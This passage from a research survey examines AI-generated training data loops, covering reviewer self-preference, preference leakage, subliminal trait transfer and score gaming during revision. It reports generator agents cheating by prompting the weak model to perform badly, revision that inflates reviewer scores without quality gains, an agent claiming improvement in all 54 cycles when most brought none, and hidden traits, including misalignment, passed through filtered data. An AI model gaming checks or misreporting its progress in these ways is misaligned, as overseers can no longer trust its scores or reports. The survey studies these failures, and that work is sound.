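The system needed an average of 6.59 rounds per accepted question, counting the first question as round one. In 80% of the 880 failed rounds Kulikov and colleagues looked at, the question was too easy for the weak model, and in 13%, the strong model couldn't answer it reliably.

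The challenger usually began with a broad question about the paper's main idea, which a small model can often answer with plausible generalities. According to the challenger's instructions, weak models score about 74% on questions of the form "explain why X works". After feedback, the challenger asked more about specific steps in an algorithm or the effect of removing one component.

The verifier is also instructed to reject questions that are too easy. The weak model is given only questions that pass the verifier, so every question that proved too easy for the weak model had already passed this check. Reading the questions was evidently a poor way to predict how the weak model would do on them.

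The loop produced 2,800 accepted questions from more than 10,000 papers. The verifier then did a final check for references to the paper, short backgrounds and malformed rubrics, and 1,300 questions passed. It had passed all 2,800 earlier in the loop, so either the final check was stricter or the verifier's verdicts were inconsistent.

### Training on the computer science questions

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the weak model on the 1,300 loop questions and another on 1,300 questions that were written in a single pass and had also been through the verifier. They tested both copies on 100 unused questions of each kind. The table shows the average share of rubric points each copy earned.

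| Training data | Test on one-pass questions | Test on loop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| One-pass questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Loop questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The model trained on the loop questions did better on both tests. Its gain was twice the other model's on the loop questions and about one and a half times as large on the one-pass questions, even though the other model had the advantage of familiar material there.

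### When the drafts are too hard

Kulikov and colleagues also generated legal questions from court opinions and other public documents. The first drafts of these questions had the opposite fault. The next table shows the two models' average scores before any training.

| Questions | Weak model | Strong model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, one pass | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.019 |
| Computer science, loop | 0.458 | 0.772 | 0.314 |
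| Legal, one pass | 0.159 | 0.717 | 0.558 |
| Legal, loop | 0.283 | 0.698 | 0.415 |

Most of the one-pass legal questions would have met the computer science thresholds, because the weak model did badly on them and the strong model did well. But on many of these questions, at least four of the weak model's five attempts scored zero, so reinforcement learning had almost no better attempts to reward.

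For the legal task, the researchers therefore replaced the thresholds with a judge that looks at the rubric and the scores from five attempts by the weak model and three by the strong one, then decides whether the weak model could learn from the question. If not, it suggests a change, such as asking the model to apply a legal rule step by step instead of recalling it. Loosening the rubric would also raise the weak model's scores, so the researchers told the judge to treat that as gaming.

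Accepted questions took 4.98 rounds on average. The standard deviation of the weak model's scores on a question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points, which gave training more variation in scores to learn from.

The researchers trained the weak model on 2,800 legal questions of each kind and tested it on PRBench-Legal, a set of 500 questions. With GPT-5 as the grader, the model scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on one-pass questions, and 0.441 after training on loop questions. The strong model scored 0.404 without extra training.

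This suggests that the flexible judge did better than the old thresholds would have, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers didn't train a model on legal questions selected by the old thresholds. We know only that those thresholds would have accepted most of the one-pass questions, and that the model trained on one-pass questions was worse. A different numerical rule, such as a minimum spread in the weak model's scores, might have worked as well as the judge.

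The test also influenced the data, because the instructions for the challenger and the judge describe PRBench and how well models do on it. The loop's questions averaged 900 characters, compared with 1,569 for the one-pass questions, so they were closer in length to PRBench's fairly short questions. Some of the gain may come from this resemblance.

### Small gains on outside questions

In a third experiment, on mathematics and physics, a question passed if the weak model got it right at most once in four attempts and the strong model at least three times. With so few attempts, chance has a large effect on which questions pass. Suppose the two models are equally good, each with a 50% chance of answering any of the challenger's questions correctly. Each question would still have about a 10% chance of passing, and at least one of seven questions would pass about half the time.

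The researchers trained the weak model on 9,000 questions from each source. On unused questions from the same two sources, accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points with loop questions and 2.42 with one-pass questions. On Principia Bench, a separate set of 2,113 questions from existing tests, accuracy started at 50.43% and rose by only 1.04 points with loop questions and 0.67 with one-pass questions. The gap between those two gains is about eight questions.

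Another measure on the same test counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts is right. By that measure, the one-pass data did slightly better, with a gain of 0.52 points compared with 0.37.

Much of the improvement came from finishing answers within the token limit. The model could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, and before training it hit that limit on 17% of its attempts at Principia Bench. This fell to 6.6% after training on one-pass questions and 1.9% after training on loop questions. Kulikov and colleagues also examined 945 attempts at held-out loop questions that were wrong before training on loop data and right afterward. In 55% of them, the untrained model had run out of tokens. Shorter reasoning is useful, but a developer might be able to teach it more cheaply.

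### Searching for better instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also used an automated search to improve the instructions for the computer science task. The search tried the current instructions on a sample of papers, then had Kimi K2.6, which also served as the challenger, diagnose the failures and edit the instructions. It kept an edit only if the pass rate rose on 25 other papers. Over 233 iterations, the pass rate rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

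These figures use looser thresholds than the main description of the task. For instance, the weak model could average up to 65%, instead of below 50%. The search also chose its edits by their results on the same 25 papers, so the pass rate on new papers would probably be lower.

One successful edit removed negative weights from the rubrics. The original instructions required three to five criteria that subtracted points for specific mistakes. The search showed that these were often misapplied, which lowered the strong model's scores without separating the two models any better. For example, if a criterion penalises the claim that more training data always helps, a judge might apply it to an answer that mentions the claim only to reject it. The new rubrics used only positive weights, none above 7.

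Other edits stopped the background from giving away the answer and corrected the rubrics' format. In some rubrics, a weight was written as the text "+8" instead of the number 8, which caused scoring to fail. Part of the higher pass rate therefore came from fixing software errors. Kulikov and colleagues don't report training a model on questions from the improved instructions, so we don't know whether those instructions produce better training data.

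### What the Autodata comparisons leave open

The loop and one-pass datasets were the same size, but the loop took far more computation. If the average of 6.59 rounds holds for all 2,800 accepted computer science questions, the challenger wrote about 18,000 questions to produce them. That is about 14 for each of the 1,300 that remained, not counting questions from the more than 7,000 papers that yielded no accepted questions.

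A fairer comparison would be to spend the same amount on one-pass questions, test them on the same two models, and keep those that pass. Both datasets would then also come only from papers that yielded a passing question, which is currently true only of the loop's dataset.

The choice of grader is another weakness. In the computer science experiment, Kimi K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, judged the answers, supplied the training rewards and marked the final tests. The trained model may have learned what Kimi rewards, and Kimi may also give higher marks to text like its own. GPT-5 regraded only the legal results, where the loop data's advantage over the one-pass data was 0.064 with GPT-5 and 0.050 with Kimi, so bias in Kimi's marking doesn't explain that result.

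Some of Autodata's agents also cheated by changing the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widens the gap without improving the question. The researchers partly fixed this by restricting what the agents could do. They also found that some accepted questions depended too heavily on particular numbers in a paper. The automated search may have made this worse by adding a rule that a question is too easy if someone could answer it without reading the paper.

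*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a later project from an overlapping team at Meta, has stronger safeguards. Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent write benchmarks for AI research agents. They point out that broken tasks and hard tasks both produce low scores, so an agent rewarded only for low scores could write impossible tasks. Each set of tasks must therefore come with a reference solution that scores at least 0.9 under the set's own grading. Judges also read the tasks for faults, and models from outside the loop attempt them to check whether they are hard only for the models inside it.

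Reading the data can also explain a test result. On one set of tasks, models scored close to the maximum. A judge read the supporting files and found that notes that should have been neutral gave away the answers.

### Difficulty as an acceptance criterion

A difficulty test can use a single model and vary the information it receives. *OpenSeeker* (2026), which produces questions for agents that search the web, keeps a question only if a strong model gets it wrong from memory but right when given the source material. The wrong answer shows that the question requires a search, and the right one suggests that the sources support the reference answer.

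*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, applies a similar test to questions about long documents. The researchers first change the names and numbers in each document so that a model can't rely on memory. A model then answers each question with and without the document. The question passes if the model meets at least 60% of the rubric's criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differ by at least 40 points. In the first round, 32.5% of the samples failed, and each got one retry with a new question.

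The AllSpark Team also measured how this test affects training. It trained one model on 3,000 samples that had passed and another on 3,000 unfiltered samples. The first scored 19.17% on a benchmark of document use and the second 17.75%, compared with 13.7% before training, so most of the gain came without the filter. The difference between the two models is about 27 of the benchmark's 1,899 tasks, which could be chance. Besides checking that questions needed the document, the filter required the answers written with it to meet 60% of the criteria. The model trained on these answers, so the filter also removed weak answers from the training data.

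Other systems aim for a particular success rate. *CasePlay* (2026) trains a model to write medical questions from case reports, and rewards each question by how often another model answers it correctly:

reward = 1 − 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|

The reward is 1 for a question that the model gets right half the time, 0.5 for an accuracy of 25% or 75%, and 0 for a question that the model always or never gets right. Equally difficult questions can differ in how much reasoning they require, so *CasePlay* adds a separate quality score based on a rubric.

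Hitting a target difficulty is hard even for strong models that can test their drafts. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five AI agents to write new tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on existing tasks and records of its attempts at them. The agents had 45 minutes per task and could test their drafts on DeepSeek. DeepSeek then tried each finished task six times, and the difficulty was acceptable if it succeeded one to four times. Only 14.6% to 25.0% of tasks met this standard, depending on the agent.

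DeepSeek itself was the agent with the most tasks in the target range, at 12, but only five of those passed the other checks. Luo and colleagues explain that the easiest way to match the original task's difficulty is to stay close to that task. A difficulty criterion can therefore reward near-copies, so it needs a separate check for novelty.

### Reviewing by running the code

Some training data contains code that the reviewer can run. In CUA-Gym, where one agent builds a task's starting and finished states and another writes the grading program, Wang and colleagues require five conditions for acceptance:

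- The script for the starting state runs without an error.
- The script for the finished state runs without an error.
- The finished state scores 1.
- The starting state scores 0.
- The grading program contains no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists.

Wang and colleagues describe one task that passed on its second version. The task was to add two "scenarios", which are saved sets of values that a user can switch between, to a spreadsheet. The optimistic scenario should have contained 650,000, 280,000, 200,000, 140,000 and 75,000, and the pessimistic one 350,000, 140,000, 100,000, 60,000 and 30,000.

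In the first version of the finished spreadsheet, both scenarios had the correct names, but both contained the pessimistic values. The grading program gave 0.30 for the names and 0.35 for the pessimistic values, but nothing for the optimistic ones. A supposedly finished spreadsheet had scored 0.65 instead of 1, so either the spreadsheet or the grading program had to be wrong. The reviewing agent listed the values it had found and the values the task required. The first agent corrected its script, and the new spreadsheet scored 1. (The published version of the first review is a reconstruction, but the second is the original.)

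A reviewer that skimmed the first spreadsheet could easily have missed the mistake, because its two scenarios had the right names and plausible numbers. The program caught the mistake by comparing every value. If it had checked only the names, the faulty spreadsheet would have scored 1 and the starting one 0, so the task would have passed immediately.

The loop stops after five rounds. Wang and colleagues found that most tasks still failing by then had ambiguous or impossible instructions, which new scripts can't fix.

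Tasks that passed the loop went through two more filters. First, models from several developers voted on whether each task was sound, which removed about 3,100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest, which removed another 1,278 that appeared impossible or trivial. Another model judged each attempt from a screenshot of the result, and if its verdicts differed too much from the grading program's scores, the task went back for repair. Together, the filters removed about 12% of the tasks the loop had accepted.

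Even after these filters, the grading programs examine only the final state of the computer, so an agent that destroys a file and then correctly recreates it earns the same score as one that edits it directly.

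## Does a reviewer favour text like its own, and what does it miss?

Running code can check whether a spreadsheet holds the right values, but most rubrics also include criteria that only a model can judge. A reviewer might wrongly pass a word problem about Mia's shopping because the generator's style resembles its own. It might also make the same mistake as the generator and add Mia's age to the bill. Or the problem might have no fault that any reader could find, yet training on it might still give the model a trait that nobody intended. These faults have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

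### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own text above equally good text from others. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, all unlabelled. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

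GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 55% of the time, at least one is biased, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The real scores also added up to more than 100% for each pair of models. The evidence was weaker when the models scored one summary at a time, as most reviewers do, and Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from every source.

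GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the better the models recognised it, the more they favoured it. This suggests that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it, though the researchers caution that the correlation doesn't prove this.

A model that writes well should get high scores from every judge, including itself, so newer studies try to separate favouritism from merit. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Self-preference can disappear when studies control for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections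 and its scores for other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. An analysis of all ten judges that allowed for this found no significant self-preference on any criterion, although the judges varied a lot.

When a question is hard, a judge may also favour its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how often the judge favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess over that rate as self-preference.

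Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) ran into the problem of difficulty in *PADMÉ*, when they built a test for judges from 1,000 pairs of customer service conversations. In each pair, the same model played the agent in both conversations but was told to perform better in one. A judge scored the two separately and was correct if it gave the better one a higher score. Three of the judges had also played the agent.

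| Judge | Accuracy on its own conversations | Accuracy on other models' conversations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.5% | 77.4% | +9.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.3% | 68.9% | −0.6 |
| Nemotron Lightning 3.5 | 52.1% | 67.8% | −15.7 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges showed no systematic self-preference and that the gaps in accuracy mostly reflect how hard the conversations were to judge. The 25 judges averaged 74.9% accuracy on gpt-oss-120b's conversations but only 65.1% on Nemotron's. The results for individual judges also support this conclusion. Mistral Large 2, which was about as accurate overall as Nemotron, scored 53% on Nemotron's conversations and about 71% on the rest, a wider gap than Nemotron's own.

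However, this test would miss a judge that overrated all its own text equally. Both conversations in a pair came from the same model, so the judge would still rank them correctly. This is the kind of self-preference that matters most in a loop, because with a fixed pass mark the judge would let through items that should fail, and repeated revision could make the bias worse.

### Shared mistakes

A reviewer with no fondness for its own style can still approve an error that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how alike two models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

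similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8), and they would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.39. Unrelated models would score 0, and the maximum is 1. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

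Goel and colleagues then asked nine judges to mark written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge passed more answers from models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen.

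This is a correlation, and similar models may share a style as well as mistakes, so the experiment doesn't fully separate shared error from a preference for familiar text. It does show that a reviewer can be biased towards models other than itself. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study dates from February 2025, so it didn't test today's strongest models.

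### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two reviewers apply the lenient pass mark from earlier, with a true-pass rate (t) of 0.9 and a false-pass rate (f) of 0.3, to 1,000 drafts, 600 of them good. A draft enters the dataset only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both pass a bad draft is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If their verdicts on bad drafts have a correlation of r, the chance is:

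f² + r × f × (1 − f)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 19.5%. The same formula works for good drafts if t replaces f.

| | Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| Two reviewers, correlation of 0.5 | 513 | 78 | 87% |
| Two independent reviewers | 486 | 36 | 93% |

An independent second reviewer removes 84 of the 120 bad drafts that the first one passed, while one whose errors correlate with the first's removes only 42. Both cost the same to run.

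The PADMÉ pipeline had two reviewers in sequence, Nemotron and then gpt-oss-120b. To check them, six people in two panels of three compared the conversations in 150 unfiltered pairs. The majority agreed with the intended ranking in 73.3% of all pairs, 84.2% of those that passed the first reviewer, and 84.6% of those that passed both. The second reviewer removed only ten pairs, eight of which were correctly labelled according to the panels. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a benefit from the second reviewer.

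Agreement between reviewers also doesn't prove that they are accurate. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), GLM-5.2 both wrote and reviewed examples of an agent delegating work to other agents, and passed 65% of them. GPT-6 Sol reviewed 100 of the examples under the same criteria and reached the same verdict on 91. By chance, two reviewers that each passed 65% of examples would agree on only about 55%.

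GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol disagreed on only nine examples, which limits how much GLM-5.2 could have favoured its own work compared with GPT-6 Sol. But the comparison included no human verdicts, so it doesn't show how often they were right. If both had passed the same 15 flawed examples, they could still have agreed on 91.

### Preference leakage

A loop's biases can also carry over into the final evaluation. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then training a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged which of the trained copies gave better answers to new questions.

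Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of the two, which is 50%. Li and colleagues make the same calculation for Gemini's student and average the two results to get a leakage score.

The real score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Student models based on Qwen2.5 14B gave a similar pattern. Every large score involved Gemini, but the score can't show which judge in a pair was more biased, because it measures disagreement between the two judges without any human verdicts.

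Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the model that generates the data can be related to the judge: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The table shows the scores for Mistral students and judges from OpenAI and Google.

| Relationship | What the researchers tested | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Each judge had written its student's training data | 23.6% |
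| Inheritance | The data came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the same students | 2.8% |

The inheritance result matters because a developer may not know which models' output a generator was trained on. An evaluator can be related to the data even if it isn't named anywhere in the pipeline.

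The judges did no better than chance at telling which answers came from their own students. But a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained recognisable patterns. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, removing stylistic features from the answers cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics.

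These experiments mainly concern the generator, but in one the teachers acted more like reviewers. They only chose the better of two existing answers, and the student trained on their choices. The leakage score was 5.2%. The training method also differed, but a model that only selects data probably passes on its preferences less strongly than one that writes it. A reviewer whose comments guide a rewrite may fall in between.

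A developer who uses one family of models to generate, review and evaluate could therefore measure an improvement that wouldn't appear under an unrelated judge. So it mattered that GPT-5 regraded Autodata's legal results, because Kimi had written the questions and supplied the training rewards.

### Traits that no reviewer can see

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only outputs that contained nothing but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal much more often. A student model also became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only correct answers and harmless-looking reasoning. Neither language models nor the researchers could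 reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

The effect appeared only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because they had the same starting point. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gives the condition as "same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

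Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose two copies of a network start with identical weights, and training changes one slightly. If the other copy then takes a small enough training step towards imitating the changed copy's outputs, on any topic, its weights also move towards the changed copy's. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a network with different starting weights.

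Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested for the effect in ordinary prose that had passed a strict reviewer. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. GPT-4o mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. A second reviewer, GPT-5 mini, rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases it checked.

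After training on 10,000 of these paraphrases, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 4 points for three other animals, though one of those three increases wasn't statistically significant. Even faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. The reviewers had judged faithfulness well, but the trait didn't depend on the meaning of the text.

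The effect is real, but it depends on how the student is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights. In one test with a wolf-loving teacher, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with and 12.9% without that prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we don't know whether the GPT results also depend on LoRA.

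The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. Where a trait spreads, it can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of Qwen models, each on numbers generated by the previous one. The tenth still mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers about animals, compared with none for the original model. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, so a behavioural test run that way would have missed the trait, but measurements of the model's internal activity still detected it.

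The risk is most direct when a developer trains a model on its own output, as *Self-Instruct* and *Constitutional AI* did. Choosing a generator with a different base model is sensible but does not remove the risk, since Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a trait passed between different architectures through ordinary language. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator for unwanted traits and recording which model produced each item.

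### Which remedies help?

The easiest way to reduce a reviewer's bias toward its own text is to hide who wrote it. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries from one of their two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the summary labelled as their own. The generator's name therefore shouldn't appear in the reviewer's prompt. But removing the name doesn't hide a familiar style, and a reviewer can share the generator's mistakes without knowing which model wrote the text.

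Instructions and rewriting don't reliably remove the bias either. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on answers that people had already compared, and measured how far GPT-4's mistakes favoured models trained on its output, with 0 meaning no favouritism. The score was 17.8 originally, 18.3 after they changed the prompt and 18.7 after they paraphrased the answers, although removing style had helped in the other experiment. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts using a separate set of examples cut the score to 7.3.

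A reviewer from another family avoids the most direct form of self-preference, and the leakage scores suggest that greater distance helps. However, models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also warns that choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people can hide its biases. Of the four judges it compared, only Skywork had no bias related to response length.

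Testing candidates on drafts that people have labelled is a better way to choose a second reviewer. Suppose the current reviewer wrongly passes 30 of 100 bad drafts, and two candidates also pass 30 each. If the first candidate passes 25 of the same bad drafts as the current reviewer and the second passes only 10, the second is the better choice, even though both are equally accurate on bad drafts. The developer should also check how many good drafts each candidate rejects. The same test applies to each member of a larger panel, such as GRA's.

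Of these remedies, only human spot checks can reveal mistakes shared by every model reviewer. The sample has to include items on which the reviewers agree, not just disputed ones, and it has to be fairly large. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen accepted items and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

People also disagree and make mistakes. In the PADMÉ check, all three panel members agreed on only 77 of the 150 pairs, so one person's verdict would have been a poor standard for that task. Human readers are also no better placed than models to detect a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

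## What happens when revision aims at the reviewer's score?

Following a reviewer's comments can raise an example's score without making the example better. Suppose a reviewer's comment on the shopping problem is that Mia's age makes it confusing. The generator adds "Her age doesn't affect the price", and the clarity score rises from 7 to 9. But the developer wanted a small model to learn to ignore irrelevant numbers by itself, and the new sentence identifies the irrelevant number for it.

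This can happen within a few rounds on one item, or over a much longer period if the developer trains a new generator on the items that passed and uses it to write the next dataset.

### Scores that rise without the quality

The best-known demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. GPT-3.5 revised 23 human-written college application essays over five rounds. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each version from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested changes. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in both roles. Three people also scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

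GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores then rose far above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both kept rising. GPT-4 also scored its essays too high, but the human scores for them rose in the later rounds as well.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 also scored every version, without seeing the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the same model with the same rubric could judge the essays fairly well as long as it hadn't taken part in the revision.

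Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The reviewer's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of a model given the same text misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays, though, the experiment could have missed a smaller gap.

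Some evidence from a newer model suggests that a reviewer should start afresh. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A fresh session that saw only the finished text scored 28.6%, while a second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which wasn't significantly worse than the fresh one. The fresh and repeated reviews also differed in language, so the gap between them may not be due to the fresh session alone.

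### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested six models from the same period and measured how far each overrated its own work:

self-bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

In the main task, each model translated sentences into English, scored its translations from −25 (many serious errors) to 0 (perfect), and revised them ten times. A graduate student rated samples of 50 translations from Yoruba to provide the true scores.

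| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

None of the three models' translations measurably improved in quality, although they became more fluent by an automatic measure. GPT-4 mistranslated a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes, writing that healthy rats had developed the disease. Both GPT-4 and the human rater scored this translation −11. Two revisions later, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "added" had become "elaborated", but the meaning was still reversed. The human rater still scored it −11, while GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

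Some of this growth in self-bias could occur even if the model learned nothing about its reviewer. The system kept a revision only if the model's own score went up, which favored revisions that the model overrated by chance. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect without revision when Llama 2 7B chose the best of several translations. Its self-bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

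Newer systems have the same problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined tools that rewrite a prompt and keep the version that scores best on a set of test items. With only 16 items, the tools' scores overstated performance by 26 points in one case and 7 in another.

### What outside information changes

Xu and colleagues also replaced the self-review with feedback from a model that had access to a correct translation. The feedback gave the place, type and severity of each error but didn't include a correction. The human score for the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. Translations by all three models in this test improved.

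*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of information with more recent reviewers. Models answered requests with requirements a program could check, such as length or particular keywords, and then revised their answers. The table shows the share of requirements the answers met in a set of 300.

| Feedback | Before revision | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
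| From a reviewer that saw only the answer | 85.1% | 68.3% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| From a reviewer that also saw the request | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| An exact list of failures from the program | 85.1% | 93.1% |

Comments from the uninformed reviewer did harm mainly by leading models to break work that was already correct. In a larger one-round test, models that received these comments fixed 90 failed requirements and broke 331 that they had met, while models that received no comments fixed 98 and broke 56.

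Many developers might leave out part of the task when they prompt a reviewer, though few would hide all of it. When the reviewer saw the user's request without the formatting rules, one round of revision still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. In a loop for training data, a reviewer that doesn't see the generator's full instructions could also make the output meet fewer requirements.

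Revising without comments can also make answers worse. When told only to revise their solutions to school mathematics problems, the models spoiled 69 of 265 correct ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a length limit by rereading the request, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly changed its work and a simulation of users, which the agent had no access to, measured whether each change helped. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought no gain or made the work worse. A stricter reviewer read the work, the changes and its own past verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. On another task, where the text itself showed whether the work had succeeded, this reviewer made no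 such mistakes.

A patent-writing experiment shows that a rising score is hard to interpret, even with a recent model. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patent applications and revised them over four rounds. When the model received a reviewer's report in each round, the reviewer's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. Without the reports, the score rose to 6.33, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on them.

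A patent attorney also scored 22 drafts, and the reviewer's scores were 1.85 points higher on average. The two sets of scores had an overall correlation of 0.72, but only 0.04 for how well an application would withstand a patent office's objections. The extra 0.38 points from the reports could therefore reflect better applications or a closer fit to the reviewer's preferences. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against treating this gain as an improvement that an expert would recognise.

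Reviewer comments can produce gains that also appear in another grader's scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one round of revision raised medical answers' scores from a separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, by 1.1 to 22.8 points across all eight settings. Favouritism within a model family is unlikely to explain the gains, because comments from a Qwen model led to larger gains than comments from GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as the grader. A single round also gives little opportunity to tailor answers to the reviewer's score. In the essay experiment, too, most of the improvement that people noticed came in the first round.

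### Stronger pressure during training

A revision loop gives the generator only a few attempts to find what raises its score. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores over thousands of attempts and changes the model itself, so it shows more clearly what optimizing for a score can do.

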